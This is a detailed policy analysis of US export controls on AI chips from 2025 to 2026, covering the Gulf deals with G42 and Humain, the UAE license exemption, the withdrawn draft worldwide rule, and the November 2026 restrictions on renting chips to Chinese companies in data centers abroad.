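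The rule would also have given BIS much more work. Besides deciding on licenses and vetting operators, the bureau would have had to publish running totals for about 150 countries, check buyers' certificates, negotiate assurances and review the quotas every year with three other departments. It estimated that companies would send it 800 more submissions, which seems low for a worldwide license requirement. Even if the estimate was right, each approved data center would have been another site that BIS's few officers abroad might need to visit.

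### Non-enforcement and removal

BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that the department also objected to the rule's "burdensome" requirements for companies.

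The text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. It still required exporters to get a license for every country, although BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce could suspend enforcement by press release. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

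Commerce worked through individual agreements, notably in the Gulf, instead of quickly replacing the rule with another general one. A draft of a new worldwide system appeared only in March 2026. BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*), in the same rule that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. The new rule restored the earlier license requirements and added new ones for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

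## The Gulf agreements and the attempt to make them a general rule

The quota system would have offered about 150 governments the same terms, but in the Gulf the United States negotiated with each government separately. Each government supported a company that wanted the chips. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) this was G42, a state-backed technology group in Abu Dhabi, and in Saudi Arabia it was Humain, an AI company that the country's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. In March 2026 Commerce drafted a worldwide rule that it linked to these deals, but the draft was dropped within the month. That July, BIS let G42 buy AI chips without a license.

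### Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The UAE's national security adviser oversaw G42, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reported that the White House liked the deal because it displaced the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

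Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties were G42 and Microsoft, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to the companies' announcement on wallstreet-online, *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*. The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. If it works like an ordinary contract, Microsoft can act on a breach but BIS cannot.

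The US government's own leverage over G42 came from its control of exports. According to CEPA, a Washington research institute, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE only under strict security requirements, and G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. CEPA also traces the AI Diffusion Rule to this deal.

G42's promises did not bind anyone else in the UAE. The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present there a year later, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. A source had also told Reuters that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

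### A campus for up to 2.5 million chips

On May 15, 2025, two days after Commerce announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was to start with a 1-gigawatt data center and grow to 5 gigawatts, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). RAND Corporation researcher Lennart Heim estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. That is 50 times the Diffusion Rule's basic national quota, although the rule would have let approved operators bring in more.

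G42 was to build the campus. According to Sun (2025), Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services. This would have made the export rules considerably easier to enforce, because the companies holding the customer records would have been subject to US law.

The two governments also agreed on a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "robust US security standards" and to "joint commitments" to protect technology. In return for access to chips, Emirati companies would help pay for AI infrastructure in the United States. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called these "dual investments" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration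 Partnership* (2025).

Trump's tour also produced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* reported that much about all the deals was unknown and that the administration might not yet have settled crucial details.

### The approvals of November 2025 and the deliveries

The administration reportedly left G42 out when it first let a limited set of companies send Nvidia chips to the UAE. In October 2025, a G42 spokesperson argued that the company had the protocols to house such chips safely and to own them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Owning the chips was a larger request than hosting them because G42 would control the hardware.

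On November 19 Commerce authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, its most advanced at the time. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not specify. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may have been unsettled when Commerce announced the approvals. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has called on BIS to clarify what Gulf companies must do.

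Chips arrived slowly. Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026, six months after the approval, that the UAE had received a first batch. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the developer completed two campus buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity in early December 2026. That matches the ambassador's original plan for the year but falls short of the 500 megawatts the embassy later advertised for 2026.

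Heim's estimate works out to about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 200 megawatts could support roughly 100,000 chips. G42's 35,000 chips would use about a third of that capacity. To fill the rest, G42 would have to buy more chips or other tenants would have to move in.

Commerce promised in November 2025 that BIS would monitor both companies' compliance. BIS does not appear to have published any findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found no violations or did not look closely.

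### What is public about the promises

The table sets out what officials and companies have disclosed about the Gulf commitments, and where the public record runs out.

| Subject | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Security | G42 keeps US chips in a separate environment with controlled access, staff screening and activity logs | The exact standards in the licenses, and how BIS tests them |
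| Reporting | Commerce required reports from G42 and Humain | What they report and how often |
| Chinese equipment and partners | G42 had to remove Huawei equipment and end ties with Chinese technology firms | How far Humain accepted similar limits |
| Chinese customers | UAE licenses limited remote access from China | The wording of the limits and any exceptions |
| Investment in the US | The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion; Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest | Whether chip deliveries depend on the money arriving |
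| Government assurances | Saudi Arabia had to give them to buy advanced chips; the UAE made joint commitments with the US | The full terms |

G42 has disclosed the most about its controls. It calls its separate environment the Regulated Technology Environment. The company release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, published by AAP, describes this environment as approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines.

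In 2026 G42 announced that it also planned to build a "Common Operating Picture", a system that would verify where the chips are and who controls them. It would use cryptography to track computing use down to the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. The UAE Embassy describes it as a pilot that gives US partners a real-time view of the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it, calling it "a voluntary framework".

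Such a system could give BIS the usage records it normally lacks. But G42 would build and run it, and its record of authorized customers would be only as reliable as G42's checks on who they are. A Chinese company renting through an Emirati subsidiary could appear in that record as a local customer. Because the framework is voluntary, G42 could presumably narrow or end it without breaking any US rule.

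### License-free chips from July 2026

On July 10, 2026 BIS removed the license requirement for the most important buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced AI chips there without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors.
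- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Any other buyer in the UAE still needs a license. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company.

The same rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a set of favored countries that includes NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in the group.

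G42 and Core42 must reapply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline. BIS did not define the phrase (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). It could mean incorporation in the United States, majority American ownership or something else. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42 (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

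Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy help decide whether a data center becomes a Validated End User, but they have no stated role in decisions about the list.

Leber and colleagues argue that when BIS gave up the licenses, it also gave up the conditions attached to them. Its limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers were license terms, so they no longer bind a company that needs no license. In their view, the UAE made no new security commitments in return and no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia.

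Morgan Lewis is more reassuring, saying that the general bans on forbidden uses and users still apply to listed companies, as does the ban on dealing in goods they know are part of a violation. But these bans do not require a company to report to BIS, screen its staff or admit inspectors, and until November 2026 they did not cover most rentals.

To justify the change, BIS praised the UAE's export control system and noted that a BIS export control officer is stationed there. It also cited trade, Emirati help in the war against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, but these three reasons are not evidence that chips in Abu Dhabi are secure.

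Critics also saw a conflict of interest on the American side. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, and she called on Lutnick to testify. These ties make it harder to trust an undisclosed security judgment, though they do not prove that anyone traded chips for private gain.

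### When the state backs the operator

State backing makes it easier for a government to keep its promises. The UAE's leaders can tell G42 to drop Huawei or turn away Chinese customers, whereas most governments would need a law, a permit condition or a subsidy to get a data center company to do so. Washington could also bargain with a single party that could commit the company, the land, the electricity and the investment money together. As long as the Emirati government supports the deal, it is unlikely to block G42's promises to BIS the way China did with its own companies in 2007.

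A state-backed company is also harder to investigate. If BIS suspected that a G42 customer was a front for a Chinese military laboratory, it would ask the Emirati authorities for records and access, which would mean asking a government to expose a company overseen by its own national security adviser. An independent regulator might welcome making an example of a private operator, but Emirati officials would have to weigh the embarrassment to their leaders, the loss of future chips and the damage to the wider relationship with Washington.

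The usual penalties are also harder to use. BIS can put a private reseller on the Entity List with little diplomatic harm, but listing G42 would be a serious move against the UAE, a military partner and major investor in the United States. The Emirati government may therefore reasonably expect Washington to settle a small violation quietly. A threat to hold back the next generation of chips would be more believable, but the July rule weakened that threat by removing the license decision that let BIS refuse them.

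If G42 became an American company, US authorities could demand its records and prosecute it in the United States. But the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, and US officials would still need Emirati consent to enter the data center.

### The draft worldwide rule of March 2026

In early March 2026, news organizations obtained details of a BIS draft that would have required licenses to export AI chips almost anywhere. Commerce confirmed that it was discussing new rules. It said it had advanced exports through its "historic Middle East agreements" and was discussing "formalizing that approach".

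Reuters and Bloomberg described the draft differently. The table compares the Reuters report by Alper and Nellis with Bloomberg's account, as summarized in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

| Size of order or installation | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 chips | Could need a license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses anti-clustering software | Simple review, with some exemptions |
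| Up to 100,000 | Government-to-government assurances | Approval from the US government before applying for a license |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | The same advance approval |
| Above 200,000 | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Strict security promises by the host government and "matching" investment in US AI |

Reuters and Bloomberg differ on when the host government would have to be involved. Reuters reported that a foreign company would need its government's assurances for an order of up to 100,000 chips. Bloomberg reported that the host government would have to take part only if one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. Reuters also described investment and security guarantees as alternatives, while Bloomberg reported that the largest projects would need both. According to Bloomberg, the draft set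 no ratio for the matching investment, so officials would have had to negotiate the amount.

By either account, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would have been well below the level at which investment mattered. Heim estimates that the campus's first gigawatt could support about 500,000 chips, which would have been above that level if a single company owned enough of them.

The anti-clustering software addressed a weakness of the old small-order exception, which was that a buyer could collect small lots of chips through several shell companies and combine them into a supercomputer. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so combining lots is harder if software keeps the chips in one order from connecting to those in others. The buyer could still use each lot separately, for instance to run finished models for customers. The software would also have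 to resist attempts to remove it by an owner who has the hardware and a strong incentive to try.

For mid-sized and large projects, the draft relied on inspections by BIS officers. A host government that had already given formal assurances would have found it awkward to turn inspectors away, but BIS would still have needed enough officers to carry out the inspections.

### The dispute over the draft

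Supporters of the Gulf approach think the United States should use the influence its chips provide while that influence lasts. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, so Washington could tie continued access to further commitments. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November approvals as a regulatory precedent and part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy". Operators' steady need for new chips would give Washington regular chances to ask for better security.

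Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the draft could help stop chip diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he feared that the administration would use the worldwide license requirements as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

How serious this objection is depends partly on which account of the draft is right. If investment was an alternative to security guarantees, as Reuters reported, a rich country could have avoided the controls by investing. If the draft required both, it would have been unfair to poorer hosts but less dangerous. In either case, the money would not have helped BIS find a missing server, and it might even have made Washington slower to punish a host whose investments it wanted to keep. The reasons BIS gave for its July rule suggest that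 Khan was right to worry.

Partner governments want to know in advance what they can buy and on what terms. The Diffusion Rule had specified both, even if they disliked the terms. Under the draft, even close allies that the Biden administration had mostly exempted would have needed licenses, and the largest projects would have depended on negotiations with no preset terms.

Fudan University in Shanghai objected on grounds of sovereignty, warning in an analysis that data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia could become something like US "enclaves", where American officials inspect servers and read operating logs. It also noted that operators would have to choose between disclosing their customers to Washington and going without chips. These drawbacks are real, though a Chinese institution has an interest in stressing them, and a host government might have to defend them to its own voters.

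The White House objected for a different reason. One of its officials told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position on export controls or the administration's wish to promote American AI abroad. An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0". Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reported that the 129-page draft was BIS's sixth version and that Trump regards chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with individual countries. A published formula would have limited his freedom to use them that way.

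On March 13 the White House budget office, which was reviewing the draft rule, updated its website to show that the rule had been withdrawn. It gave no explanation. According to Morgan Lewis, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule.

That left the US to negotiate with countries individually. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other partners, and Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. But the Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that US officials spent a year in intensive high-level talks with the UAE before Trump's visit, and it doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries at once. The Gulf states were also unusually rich, and a host that cannot offer a trillion dollars would have to bargain with something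 else.

### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's general offer to other countries is now a sales program. Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and Commerce invited proposals in March 2026, three days after the draft rule's withdrawal appeared on the website. Groups of companies led by American industry propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. A group can maintain a complete package for any buyer, or form for a single deal and supply only the parts needed. According to IFP, the packages that Commerce selects are to receive federal financing, faster export licensing and diplomatic support.

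The program's main requirements apply to the sellers. Trump's order requires them to comply with export controls and US policies on end users, but the published descriptions don't list any promises a host government must make before its country can receive a package. Commerce could still ask for assurances when it licenses the chips. A host might then face unexpected conditions on a package sold to it as a partnership.

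IFP recommended that Commerce set minimum security measures for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of computing power. These would include checks on customers, cybersecurity and protection against smuggling. IFP also wanted Commerce to favor cloud services run by American companies, at least in countries that are not close allies. An American operator can identify its customers, keep records of how they use the chips and cut off those who break the rules, so BIS would depend less on the host's police and regulators.

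Many governments want American technology without depending on the United States for it, and a data center run by an American company gives them less control than one they own. IFP suggests placing the servers inside the host country and using confidential computing, a hardware method that protects data while a chip is processing it. Together, these measures could reassure the host government that the operator cannot read its data, but confidential computing would leave the operator with less evidence of what a customer is doing with the chips.

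## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

After the March draft failed, Chinese companies could still legally rent AI chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. An interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals worldwide. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties. The Gulf states had received chips in return for promises and investment, whereas these five countries have to negotiate with the restrictions already in place.

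An interim final rule takes effect before the public can comment on it. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and may still change the text.

### Who needs a license

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts rentals by controlling the supply of chips to data centers. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data center that gives a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5) or Macau. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The data center can be in any country. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

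In the EAR, "knowledge" covers both what a company actually knows and its awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. If an operator advertises computing power to AI developers in Shenzhen, its server supplier cannot safely ship without asking who the customers will be.

The rule still applies to chips assembled into foreign-made servers. The EAR usually exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US content, but Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers cannot use this exemption when they know of a rental that needs a license.

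The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, posts or videos that each user of a shop or social network sees. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same national security threat. But a Chinese social media company could use the same rented chips to recommend posts during the day and train a language model at night. An operator relying on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

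The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. (Under a September 2026 executive order, "super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The old rules were inconsistent because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Southeast Asia needed a license to buy one advanced server but could rent a thousand without a license.

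There is also a case for treating rentals more leniently than sales. An operator can cut off a renter, whereas nobody can easily recover chips already in China. The United States has also relaxed its controls on sales. Under a January 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS considers license applications to sell some chips to China, including chips about as powerful as the H100. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and a supplier's shipments of a given product to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to users in the United States.

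### The threshold in chips

The rule applies only when a data center provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or a smaller number of newer chips. Nvidia's published figures for the B200 give about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. The B300, the processor in the GB300 systems that Commerce approved for G42 and Humain, performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 60,000, so about 200 reach the threshold.

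| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| A chip at the January 2026 limit for possible sales to China | 21,000 | 571 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 processors, so a data center would pass the threshold with three racks.

The new threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that BIS allowed each buyer under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes that earlier limit as a low amount of computing power that posed no significant national security risk. The new threshold applies to Chinese companies, though, which BIS has more reason to worry about.

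A company that rented exactly 12 million TPP could not train a leading model in a useful time. The chips would have a combined peak speed of 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. If they achieved 40% of that, they would perform about 5 × 10^22 operations a day. They would need more than five years to reach 10^26 training operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed models. But 12 million TPP amounts to a few hundred modern chips, which are enough to adapt an existing model, run experiments or serve a finished model to many users. BIS says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

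The threshold also depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, and apparently not on how long it uses them. A customer with 700 H100s for a year would stay below the limit, while one with 800 for a week would exceed it, although the first would get far more computing done.

The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

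A Chinese company could still try to rent just under the threshold from each of ten unconnected operators. The separate clusters would be of little use for training one large model, but the company could run a smaller project on each. No operator would see the total, and BIS could probably calculate it only by comparing customer records from several countries.

### When the rental begins after the chips arrive

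Suppose an operator outside China buys 4,000 B200s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary. The rented chips total 18 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Who needs a license depends on when the rental begins.

| Timing | Who needs a license | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier knows about the planned rental before it ships the chips | The supplier | To ship them |
| The operator agrees to the rental after the chips arrive | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer | To start using them for the Chinese company |
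| The rental began before November 19, 2026 | The data center | To continue the service after February 17, 2027 |

A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the rule can apply to a new rental even if the servers do not move. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty is the same whether or not the company that holds the chips took part in the original sale, so it also covers someone who bought the servers secondhand.

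An operator with an existing rental has 90 days to obtain a license. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". The government may have chosen to threaten future supplies because a rental that was lawful when it began involves no new shipment or change of use to punish. The threat gives an operator good reason to comply if it needs to buy chips next year, but less if it plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

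Ninety days is also a short time to obtain a US government license. An operator would have to identify its customer's ultimate parent, describe the service and wait for a decision. It must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it, so it could miss the deadline because officials had not finished their review.

Companies also have to worry about their past rentals. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Many operators relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, under which providing computing capacity was generally not an export. If the government now maintains that some of those projects already broke the rules, an operator that applies for a license may be giving the government evidence against itself, which could discourage the disclosures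 BIS needs.

The legal objection is more serious for old rentals than for new ones, because a company that signed a Chinese customer in 2024 could not have read the November 2026 rule first. Some past deals may still have been unlawful for other reasons, since the 2009 opinion never protected an operator that bought chips under false pretenses or let a buyer take them elsewhere.

The Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS more direct authority over rentals. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. The bill would also let it regulate remote access to them. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, without having to treat it as a new use of a chip or threaten the operator's next shipment. BIS would have a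 clearer violation to investigate, but it would still need the host government's help because the bill would not give US officials the right to enter a foreign data center.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, who had never seen a BIS rule that the agency did not write. Who wrote the rule does not affect what it requires, but it may matter in practice, because BIS's licensing officers and agents abroad have to apply the rule and would know best what they can check.

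The government also used the 2018 act to skip the usual round of public comments before a rule takes effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign rentals and operators time to stock up on chips. But without a comment period, operators and host governments had no chance to point out problems with the threshold or the deadline before they had to comply.

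### What BIS cannot check from Washington

The rule requires chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS can review what an exporter knew by asking for its emails and sales records, especially if the exporter is American. It is much harder for BIS to find out whether a foreign operator told the exporter the truth.

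An operator in Thailand might say it rents only 600 H100s to Chinese companies. To check this, BIS would need the operator's contracts, its records of which chips each customer used and perhaps the company registers of several countries. The contracts could show that the operator rents another 400 chips to a local software company, and a register might show that this company has a Chinese parent. That would bring the total to 1,000 chips and put the operator over the threshold.

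The Thai authorities could compel the operator to produce these records if Thai law allowed it, but BIS could only ask for them and threaten to cut off future chips if the operator refused. The host government therefore has more to do under this rule than under the earlier controls, because letting inspectors in to count chips would not show whether Chinese companies were renting them.

Operators also face legal risks when they turn customers away. An operator that ends a rental early because of a US rule may have broken its contract under local law. If it does business in China, the customer might also sue it there under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A host government could remove the contract problem by writing the restriction into its own law or into data center permits, but it would be publicly adopting a US measure against Chinese companies.

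BIS's main penalty, putting an operator on the Entity List, also does not automatically restrict the operator's subsidiaries. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 that would have extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027. A listed operator could therefore try to buy through a subsidiary, and the supplier would have to notice the connection.

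### Licenses for five countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters have needed a license since November 19 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary. Transfers within those countries also need a license. An Indonesian-owned bank with no Chinese customers must wait for BIS's approval, just like a company that rents chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for goods already in transit.

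The rule also affects chip designers in these countries. BIS requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centers, and therefore need a license, unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license.

The rule describes the five as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reports that the US is concerned they could serve as routes to China. Public evidence of such routes exists for Southeast Asia, including the US indictment over Super Micro servers that companies in the region allegedly sent on to China. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain this way. The US government may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but other governments cannot tell what distinguishes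 Brazil from its neighbors.

The treatment of the United Arab Emirates makes the choice look less consistent. Smugglers reportedly used the UAE as well as Malaysia and Singapore, but BIS dropped the license requirement for the UAE's main buyers four months before it imposed one on the other two countries. A government in Southeast Asia could conclude that getting a good deal from Washington matters more than keeping smuggling low.

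The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary gives no test for removing a country. Such a test would help BIS, because a government deciding whether to pass an unpopular law wants to know whether the law would end the license requirement.

### The exemption for American companies

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need the new country license. In return, BIS requires reports on the shipments. Stan says these reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

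The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company both want 10,000 chips for data centers in the same industrial park, Microsoft can receive them as soon as its supplier can ship. The Malaysian company has to apply for a license, and it can't promise its customers a delivery date until BIS decides. Its lenders may also charge more or wait for the license before lending. Even if BIS eventually approves every application, some customers will choose the cloud company that can start sooner.

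A local company that owns land, a building and a power connection could still lease space to an American company that brings its own chips. One that wants to buy chips and sell computing time under its own name is in a worse position. Host governments that hoped to build up local cloud companies will therefore dislike the exemption more than those that mainly wanted construction, rent and tax revenue.

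The distinction is reasonable from BIS's point of view. US courts can reach American companies' records and executives, and these companies have far more to lose from a violation. The rule's first part also applies to them, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still cannot provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from chips that need a license for that use.

But the exemption gives the host government less reason to cooperate. If American companies can keep building in a country without a license, much of the investment may come whether or not its government helps BIS. Local companies that could press their government to cooperate may also shrink or sell their projects to American owners. The US government would then rely more on companies it can regulate directly and less on the host, at least in the American-run part of the industry.

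### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

BIS's 2022 policy on end-use checks punished companies when their governments prevented an inspection. The November rule also threatens governments directly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce will monitor for "countries that tolerate evasion" and will consider these responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
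- a lower status for the country in US export controls
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

Import restrictions could be the most powerful of these penalties. A chip license affects a few dozen companies, but a restriction on a country's exports to the United States could affect manufacturers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI servers. They would have reason to press their government to act against data centers, even if the data center industry opposed it. The threat is less believable for small violations, because Americans who buy those goods would also pay for the penalty.

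The threat of new chip licenses has already weakened somewhat for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, because they already need licenses. BIS could only apply the requirement more strictly, for instance by refusing more applications. The threat is stronger against countries not yet on the list, such as Vietnam or India, which might tighten their checks to stay off it.

The rule's summary does not define what it means to tolerate evasion. The term could cover a government that refuses to investigate a smuggler whom BIS has identified, and penalties could change that government's behavior. It could also cover a government that investigated but needs a new law because no existing local law applied. If the term also covers a government that knew nothing about a rental hidden behind several shell companies, penalties would only punish it for missing what BIS had also missed.

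This uncertainty could make host governments less willing to investigate. An honest investigation may reveal that thousands of chips went missing, and the publicity could bring the penalties the government wanted to avoid. To encourage investigations, the United States would have to treat a case a host uncovers and prosecutes as evidence of cooperation, and say so in advance.

### Nvidia's halt and Indonesia's response

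The rule allows chip shipments to the five countries under license, but Nvidia has been more restrictive than the rule. By November 26, Dell and Supermicro had told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia was holding back their servers, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (Almira, 2026) also reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold shipments. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Brazil, the fifth country, was not among those named.

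Nvidia had its own reasons for caution. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip diversion, and returned on November 23. Commerce had also blacklisted Megaspeed and other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A supplier in that position may find it safer to stop all shipments than to judge each customer. The halt hurt the host countries more than the rule alone would have, because companies that might have qualified for a license could not get servers either.

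Indonesia's minister for communication and digital affairs, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures in response on November 27. The government would agree on a common position among its ministries, continue to enforce its rules against misuse of digital infrastructure, and ask US officials to clarify how the licenses would work. Hafid said the rule could create short-term uncertainty for companies building data centers but would not affect most AI services the public uses. Her ministry had received no official notice of the halt from the companies.

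Hafid also urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Operators that did this thoroughly could answer the two questions on which the US rule depends. But the announcement included no new legal duty, penalty or power for officials to examine customer records, so an operator that profits from a Chinese renter could ignore her advice until the government made it a condition of doing business.

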